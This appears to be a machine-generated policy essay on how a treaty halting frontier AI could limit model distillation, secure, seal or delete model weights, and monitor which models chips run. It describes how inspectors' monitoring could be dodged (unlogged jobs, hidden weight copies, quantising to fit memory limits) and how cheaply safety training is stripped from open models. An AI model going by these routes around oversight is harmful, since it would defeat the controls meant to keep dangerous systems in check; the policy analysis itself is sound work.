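The next table shows how long each company would take to collect 800,000 exchanges at its average rate, and at rates 90% and 99% lower. The figures are only a rough illustration because they count every exchange as a usable example, which understates the time a copier would need, and apply Anthropic's estimate for reasoning tokens to whole exchanges.

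| Company | Before the new defences | With 90% less | With 99% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | half a day | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| DeepSeek | 1 day | 9 days | 3 months |
| Moonshot | 3 days | 1 month | 11 months |
| Z.ai | 4 days | 6 weeks | 13 months |
| Xiaomi | 40 days | 13 months | 11 years |

An 11-month wait is too long for a company racing a moving frontier, because by then its teacher is no longer one of the best models. After a halt, the company can wait that long, so a 99% reduction could be very effective today and much less so under a treaty, unless the defenders use the extra months to make the copied abilities less dangerous.

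A hidden group would start from a much lower rate than any of these companies, since it has less money and fewer people to manage accounts. It would also have plenty of time to train, since sixteen H100s can distil a student from 800,000 examples in a few days. Its scarce resource is therefore probably the teacher's answers, and restricting them would slow it down more than taking away some of its chips.

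All these figures concern new answers, but large collections of answers already exist, and no defence that a company builds now can recover them. Anthropic's February and September counts add up to more than 200 million exchanges, about 250 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its student models. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations it had bought from data vendors, and resellers of access to Claude often record their customers' conversations without telling them.

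Fortunately, the collections contain answers from models that are no longer the best. Alibaba targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Z.ai targeted Opus 4.8. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If a halt began in December 2026, a student model trained only on last summer's transcripts would copy models some way below the capped frontier.

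### Treaty terms on access

None of the thresholds in the MIRI draft or the three rival proposals depends on how many answers a customer takes from a model. Even Miotti and colleagues' licence for changes that raise capability applies to whoever trains the student model, not to the company that sells the answers. Drafters who want to add terms on access could take most of them from AI companies' existing practices.

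The first would be a common standard for checking customers. It would have to cover every provider of a model near the capped frontier, as well as the cloud platforms and resellers that offer access to these models. Otherwise copiers would go to whichever provider checked least. A common standard would also help the companies that take the problem seriously. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. Distillers are paying customers, so a company that lets them in earns more. The temptation to do so would grow after a halt, since companies could no longer attract customers with better models.

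Limits on bulk use would work only together with such checks. The time a copier needs is

days = N / (a × q)

where N is the number of answers it wants, a is the number of accounts it controls, and q is the number of answers each account can get in a day. With a limit of 50 a day, one account would need 44 years to collect 800,000 answers. A hundred accounts would need 160 days, and 3,500 accounts, about as many as Alibaba used at its peak, would need less than five. The limit on each account matters little if a copier can open as many accounts as it likes.

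Fifty answers a day is enough for most people who chat with a model, so a treaty could let them use it without proving who they are. Businesses need far more. A legitimate software company with a few AI agents can easily exceed the average of around 860 exchanges a day per account that Alibaba's campaign reached at its peak. Such customers would need a licence, and the provider or an inspector would have to know what they did with the answers. The limit also wouldn't prevent narrow copying, because one account could still collect 6,000 answers about a single subject in four months. For dangerous subjects, refusing to answer is a better protection than limiting the number of answers.

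If providers had to keep records, inspectors who found a hidden student and its training data could use them to learn which customer had obtained the answers. Records of who bought how much would reveal little about customers. Records of complete conversations would be more useful, but they would include medical questions and business secrets, and some businesses pay for services that don't store their conversations. As a compromise, providers could keep a short code computed from each answer. Inspectors could then check whether a seized text matched a code, without the provider having stored the text. This would fail if the copier had reworded the answers.

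Stored transcripts are the hardest to control. The 4 billion tokens used to train DeepSeek's students take up about 16 gigabytes, at about four characters per token, and fit on a memory stick. Inspectors who can't find a cluster of 16 chips won't be able to find a memory stick. A treaty could still ban people from selling transcripts or using them to train an unauthorised student. The ban on sales would probably be more effective, because sellers have to advertise. It would also protect the people whose conversations resellers record. Requiring everyone to delete every transcript would be a mistake, because companies keep records of their own AI use for ordinary reasons and nobody could verify that copiers had complied.

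None of these terms would affect teachers whose weights are public, because a copier can run those without any provider.

### Enforcement by the states involved

American agencies accuse companies in China of copying models made by companies in the United States. In the MIRI draft, these two countries' governments supply the inspectors who approve training. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, while Beijing denies that anything improper happened. Each government would have to trust the other to enforce rules about a practice they don't describe in the same way.

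The leader and the follower also have different interests. In the example based on Gan's model, losing all access to the leader's models adds about a year and a half to the follower's catch-up time. If China is the follower, it would presumably want something in return for accepting strict terms. One possibility is licensed access for Chinese customers, since Anthropic doesn't currently sell Claude in China. This would fit with the MIRI draft, which uses continued access to AI as a reason to join.

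A treaty could also let declared companies distil existing models, but only in monitored data centres and only up to the capped frontier. American and Chinese companies would end up roughly level. That would be compatible with the aim of preventing superintelligence, provided inspectors made sure that nobody went further, but it would be unacceptable to a government that joined to preserve its lead.

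The terms would also have to bind American companies. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off access to open Chinese models. Rules that protected only American teacher models would confirm Beijing's complaint about a double standard.

Writing the treaty's terms as rules about access would help. Sokhansanj explains that American law gives little support for treating distillation as theft. Copyright and patent law don't fit, and a trade secret claim is weak because the copier sees only what any customer can see. Breaking a company's terms of service isn't usually a computer crime, but using a false identity to evade a ban might be. A treaty could likewise prohibit fraudulent access without deciding who owns a model's answers, which the two governments are unlikely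 to settle.

The United States and China would still need evidence that both could accept. Accusations of copying now depend on account records that only the provider and perhaps its own government can examine. A joint technical body could have the right to inspect the records behind a specific accusation, under rules that protect other customers. American companies would be reluctant to show Chinese inspectors how they detect copying, because this would help the next campaign. Chinese companies would be equally reluctant to open their training data.

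Cooperation should be easiest against small, unregistered groups. Neither government gains if criminals or terrorists obtain a copy of a model that can hack hospitals or help make a pathogen. Both could require identity checks and refusals at home without first agreeing on what Alibaba or DeepSeek did.

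## Securing, withholding and deleting model weights

Rules about customers and queries can't stop someone who has the model itself. The case for tolerating hidden distillation depends on student models being worse than their teachers, at least at first. But a copy of the weights is exactly as good as the original, so anyone who downloads or steals them has the same model immediately and needs distillation only to make a smaller one.

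Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting a model can monitor how people use it, slow or cut off their access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, and the main obstacle is memory. The chips must hold the weights to answer at a useful speed. Barnett put the best open models at about one terabyte earlier this year. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. The size of the file depends on how many bits the owner uses to store each parameter:

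bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

| Parameters | 4 bits each | 8 bits each | 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (a distilled student) | 16 GB | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 5,600 GB |

The MIRI draft counts memory as well as speed. A cluster must move to a monitored site if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the equivalent of 16 H100s. A model with a trillion parameters fits within that limit at 8 bits per parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, is slightly too big for an exempt cluster even at 4 bits.

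The margin is thin, because at 3.5 bits per parameter the model would take 1,225 gigabytes, though it would lose some quality and have little room left for the text it was working on. An owner could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which doesn't count toward the draft's limit, and accept slow answers. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to hinder training across scattered sites. It may be just as useful against people who run very large models, but it doesn't restrict a distilled student, which fits on one chip.

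### Weights that are already public

Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025. Toh and Jain point out that many public models are modified versions of a fairly small number of originals. A treaty's drafters would care mostly about the strongest few. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the public frontier, and Amazon's Ergo is about six months behind. Mistral has published its Large 4.

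Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Websites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think would stop many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty couldn't prevent people from using published weights, so every hidden group can start from the best open model available at the halt, however well the treaty works afterwards.

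That level is already high in hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits five months after Mythos Preview appeared. In a joint report in November, the chairmen of two US House committees concluded from this that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The lag had shrunk very little, but the chairmen argue more convincingly that five or six months no longer gives much safety when the capability being matched is this dangerous.

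Attackers already use such models. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models are weaker than Z.ai's or Moonshot's latest, which suggests an attacker doesn't need the best open model to do damage.

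### What safeguards on open models are worth

Removing the refusals from an open model has been cheap for years. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars. The cost has risen as models have grown, but it is still trivial compared with the cost of training one.

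Tests of the published version are therefore a poor guide to what people will actually run. A model may pass every safety test, and people may then make hundreds of modified versions that would have failed and that nobody tests before use. For an open release, the useful test is of a version whose safeguards the testers have removed as best they can. OpenAI did something like this with its gpt-oss models in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that even versions it had retrained for harm stayed below its high-risk thresholds.

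Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than teaching the model to withhold it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained without harmful examples resisted later tampering ten times as well as models with defences added after training, though removing the examples may also remove useful abilities. Moonshot says it took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

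This probably protects more against biological weapons than against hacking, which a strong programming model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can learn by practising.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro by 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. Outsiders had less than two weeks between the announcement and the publication of the weights, after which no test result could have prevented their release.

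### Guarding the weights that companies keep

Most of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can get their weights only through a leak or theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, provides the usual standard for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attacker can spend |
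|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

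In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that companies' security commitments varied widely. Some had committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment. Outside research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace and a victim might not disclose the theft.

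Some improvements are quick, such as limiting how fast data can leave a company's building. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1,400 gigabytes would pass through a connection of 10 gigabits a second in under 20 minutes, but would take 13 days at 10 megabits a second. Such a limit is practical because even a service writing a million tokens a second sends only about 32 megabits of text each second. Securing the supply of hardware and the buildings themselves would take years, according to Bengio and colleagues, and companies lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have.

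A treaty aimed at small hidden groups needs weights secured to at least SL3 everywhere, since crime syndicates and dishonest employees are the most likely to steal weights and sell them to such a group. The risk of theft by governments outside the treaty is a reason to want SL4. SL5 matters most between the United States and China, but the treaty might still hold after a theft between them, because each side already has strong models and inspectors would be watching its large clusters.

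RAND's levels may now overstate how secure a company is. They classify attackers by how many people and how much money they have, but a small group with a capable model may be able to attack like a much larger one, so a company that met SL3 in 2024 would have to do more to stop the same ten people today.

After a halt, stolen weights keep their value for as long as the treaty lasts, just as collected answers do, and thieves can keep trying. If each site that holds a copy has a probability p of losing it in any year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one loss from m sites in T years is

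1 − (1 − p)^(m × T)

The table uses an invented risk of 1% a year for each site.

| Sites holding a copy | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 20 | 63% | 87% | over 99% |

If a halt might last decades, the number of copies of a model matters as much as how well each one is secured. A provider with customers around the world will want its model in many data centres, so the treaty would have to balance speed of service against the risk of a leak. The MIRI draft would also create new copies, because its technical body may ask for any model trained under inspection, including intermediate versions, and would then have to guard them all.

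### Stronger models that outsiders have never used

When the halt begins, a company may hold models better than any it sells. Outsiders can't distil these models, but a thief could take one. Suppose some harm becomes possible one unit of capability above the best public model, and a company has an unreleased model two units above it. People who distil the public model would never reach the dangerous level, but someone who stole the unreleased one would have a model above that level the same day. The most capable model a hidden group could obtain is therefore the best one anyone has trained, released or not.

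The treaty could allow supervised use of such a model, require that it be sealed or require its owner to delete it. Under supervised use, approved people run the model in a monitored building for agreed purposes, such as finding flaws in critical software. Sealing means encrypting the weights and storing them so that nobody can run the model unless both governments agree.

Splitting the key makes the joint decision possible. Suppose the key is 1011. The American custodian gets a random number, say 0110, and the Chinese custodian gets 1101. Each digit of the key is 1 where the two shares differ and 0 where they match, so the custodians can rebuild the key together. A custodian with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. A real key would have 256 digits.

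| Option | Who can use the model | Main cost | What inspectors can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | Approved people, for agreed work | A continuing risk of theft or misuse | What the declared copies are doing |
| Sealing | Nobody, unless both governments agree | Defenders lose the model's help | That the sealed copy stays sealed |
| Deletion | Nobody | The model is gone for good | That the copies they saw are gone |

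Supervised use makes most sense for a model whose main danger is hacking, because defenders need the best available model to find flaws before copies of weaker models spread. A model that could do most of the work of AI research is a better candidate for sealing, because it would help defenders less relative to its danger, and a single misuse could break the ceiling that the treaty depends on. The table of leaks suggests that deleting the spare copies is worthwhile in every case.

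None of the three tells inspectors whether another copy exists somewhere else.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

Although an owner can show that he has a model by running it, he can't prove that he has deleted every copy. Inspectors may watch him wipe a disk and still not know whether he kept a copy on another.

Barnett calls verified deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, and ordinary training makes it harder. He explains that developers run many instances of a model on different hardware during training and save numerous intermediate versions, so hundreds of copies may exist before anyone tries to count them. A company could keep tamper-proof logs from the start, but he warns that a determined insider might still get the weights out of the hardware without leaving a record. The company itself could do this far more easily than an outsider.

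Older treaties dealt with things inspectors could count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have confirmed that most no longer exist. The MIRI draft treats chips the same way, with serial numbers, supervised destruction and a certificate for each one. Model weights are harder to count, because a 1.4-terabyte file fits on a drive that anyone can buy in a shop.

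Scher and colleagues implicitly rely on controlling hardware rather than weights when a country leaves their agreement. The country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters under supervision. This makes sense because the departing government will keep its weights whatever it promises, but inspectors can at least deprive it of the machines best suited to using and improving them.

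A deletion requirement could also penalise honesty. If one government deletes its strongest model and the other secretly keeps a copy, the honest one is worse off and can't prove that the other cheated. Joint sealing avoids part of this problem because each side knows the other can't recover a sealed model without its help, but a secret copy would still give the cheat an advantage. Neither government should agree to give up a model on terms that make sense only if the other side actually deletes its own.

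### Monitoring what the chips run

If a dangerous model exists and nobody can prove it has been deleted, inspectors have to watch for its use. Barnett thinks that creating such a model should trigger monitoring of all its developer's inference and surveillance to make sure the weights don't leave, and that even this may come too late.

Inspectors could look at what people ask the models to do. AI companies already search their traffic for customers who seem to be making biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive these searches are or whether they would stay reliable as models improved. The searches also involve reading private conversations, which most countries would accept less readily from foreign inspectors than from a company.

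Checking which model the chips are running reveals much less. The operator of a data centre declares every job and the model it used. Inspectors then rerun a random sample on their own copies of the approved models and see whether the answers match. If they check a share q of the jobs and n of the declarations are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If inspectors checked a 1% sample of declarations, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false declaration if there were 300, and about a 39% chance if there were 50. A cheat might leave a job out of the log, so inspectors would also have to measure power and chip activity to confirm that the declared jobs account for all of the computing. Even then, they would learn only that an approved model was running, so somebody would still have to look at the requests if that model could do dangerous work.

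Some methods for enforcing a training cap don't help when the danger comes from using a finished model. The MIRI draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, which stops training but leaves inference running, because training needs much faster connections. The draft's cruder remedy is to make owners switch off any chips that inspectors can't confirm are obeying the rules. Applying this to inference could deprive countries of the AI services that Scher and colleagues count on to attract them to the treaty.

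Monitoring works only at sites that inspectors know about. To prevent anyone from running a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter elsewhere, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored clusters to less than 500 gigabytes of memory, about the memory of six H100s. No practical limit would prevent someone from running a distilled model with 32 billion parameters. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to control a large dangerous model that only its developer has, but it works poorly for models that are public or small.

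### The dispute over open weights

A treaty that kept dangerous weights private would sacrifice some benefits of open models. People can study these models, adapt them to neglected languages and use them to process private data on their own machines. Gomes stresses their importance to poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips, so most governments can't train a large model and many can't rent the hardware in their own country. Without open weights, they would depend on a few foreign companies, which could raise prices or cut them off.

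Gomes also argues that restrictions shift risk without reducing it, because people who can't get a model openly will turn to smuggled chips, unregulated foreign services or unofficial copies, where nobody can see what they do. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Closed models' safeguards can be removed too, he adds, because many companies let customers retrain the models. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

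The displacement objection is strong against a ban by one country, whose citizens can download a model from another. It is weaker against a treaty that binds both the United States and China, since few other places would offer new models near the frontier. People could also keep every open model they already had. On closed models, Toh and Jain have a good reply, which is that a provider that notices a customer stripping out safeguards can shut down the modified model, while nobody can shut down a downloaded copy. They would restrict only models at or near the frontier and keep weaker ones open.

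Gomes would prefer to build the controls into chips, so that people could verify what a chip was running and share weights widely. This might eventually be better, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms strong enough to resist capable states would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Chips already in use lack these mechanisms. If a halt came soon, governments would have to restrict the release of weights or accept whatever companies choose to publish.

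The remaining objection is that countries would depend on foreign providers. A treaty could partly address this by guaranteeing poorer countries access to hosted models at a fixed price, with servers in several regions so that no single government could shut them all down. But each extra site would increase the risk of the weights leaking, and countries that have seen other guarantees fail may reasonably prefer to have their own copy.

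American politics is moving towards more open models. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but their twelve recommendations also include an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They worry that without one, companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Their inquiry examined this choice (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). A bill to promote American open models was already moving through Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

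The chairmen are mainly concerned with who made a model because they fear hidden flaws and dependence on Beijing. A model's origin hardly matters for a treaty. If someone can strip the safeguards from a Chinese model for a few thousand dollars, they can presumably do the same to an American model of similar size, and that model would help a hidden group just as much.

The two aims are compatible up to a point. An American open model no stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro would give companies their alternative while giving hidden groups almost nothing they can't already download. China might also accept a limit. Its government has promoted open models as a way to gain international influence, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

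### Terms on weights, and when they must start

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft forbids a company from publishing the weights of an existing model or sets a minimum standard for securing them. A company could therefore obey every limit on training and still publish the weights of its best model a year into the halt. Scher and colleagues come closest to addressing this in the preparatory steps, where they propose that the United States work with China on standards for open weights related to biological and similar weapons.

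A bar on release should use a fixed level of capability instead of the test many people prefer, marginal risk, which is how much each release adds to the risk from what is already public. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the last, the total would be 2.6 times the original, although no single step looked alarming. A natural level is that of the best open model at the halt, with separate limits for hacking, biology and AI research because a model can be ahead in one and behind in another. Testers should measure these skills after removing the model's safeguards.

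Companies would also have to list every model above a certain size, with the location of each copy and the people who can access it. This list would serve a similar purpose to the Washington Naval Treaty's list of ships to scrap. Inspectors could compare it with records of chip use and ask what each large training run had produced. It could include a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the weights, so that inspectors could tell whether a seized file was an exact copy. A slightly retrained copy would have a different fingerprint, so inspectors would have to compare the weights directly. The list couldn't prove that no other copy existed, but it would make keeping an unlisted copy an obvious violation that an employee could report.

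The ban on releasing weights has to start before the halt, and preferably when serious talks begin. A company that expected a ban would have good reason to publish early, either on principle or to win users, and a single upload would permanently give hidden groups a more capable model to start from. Governments can give chip owners 120 days to register their chips, as the MIRI draft does, because the chips will still exist when that period ends. A similar grace period for weights would encourage companies to publish them before it ended.

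Minimum security must also be in place by then, since later improvements can't recover weights that have already been stolen. The list of models should come early too, because the longer a company has between hearing of the treaty and declaring its copies, the more of them it can scatter.

Inspectors can delay monitoring inference only if no existing model is dangerous enough to need it. If one is, they should be monitoring its developer's data centres before the halt takes effect, while they still know where the weights are.
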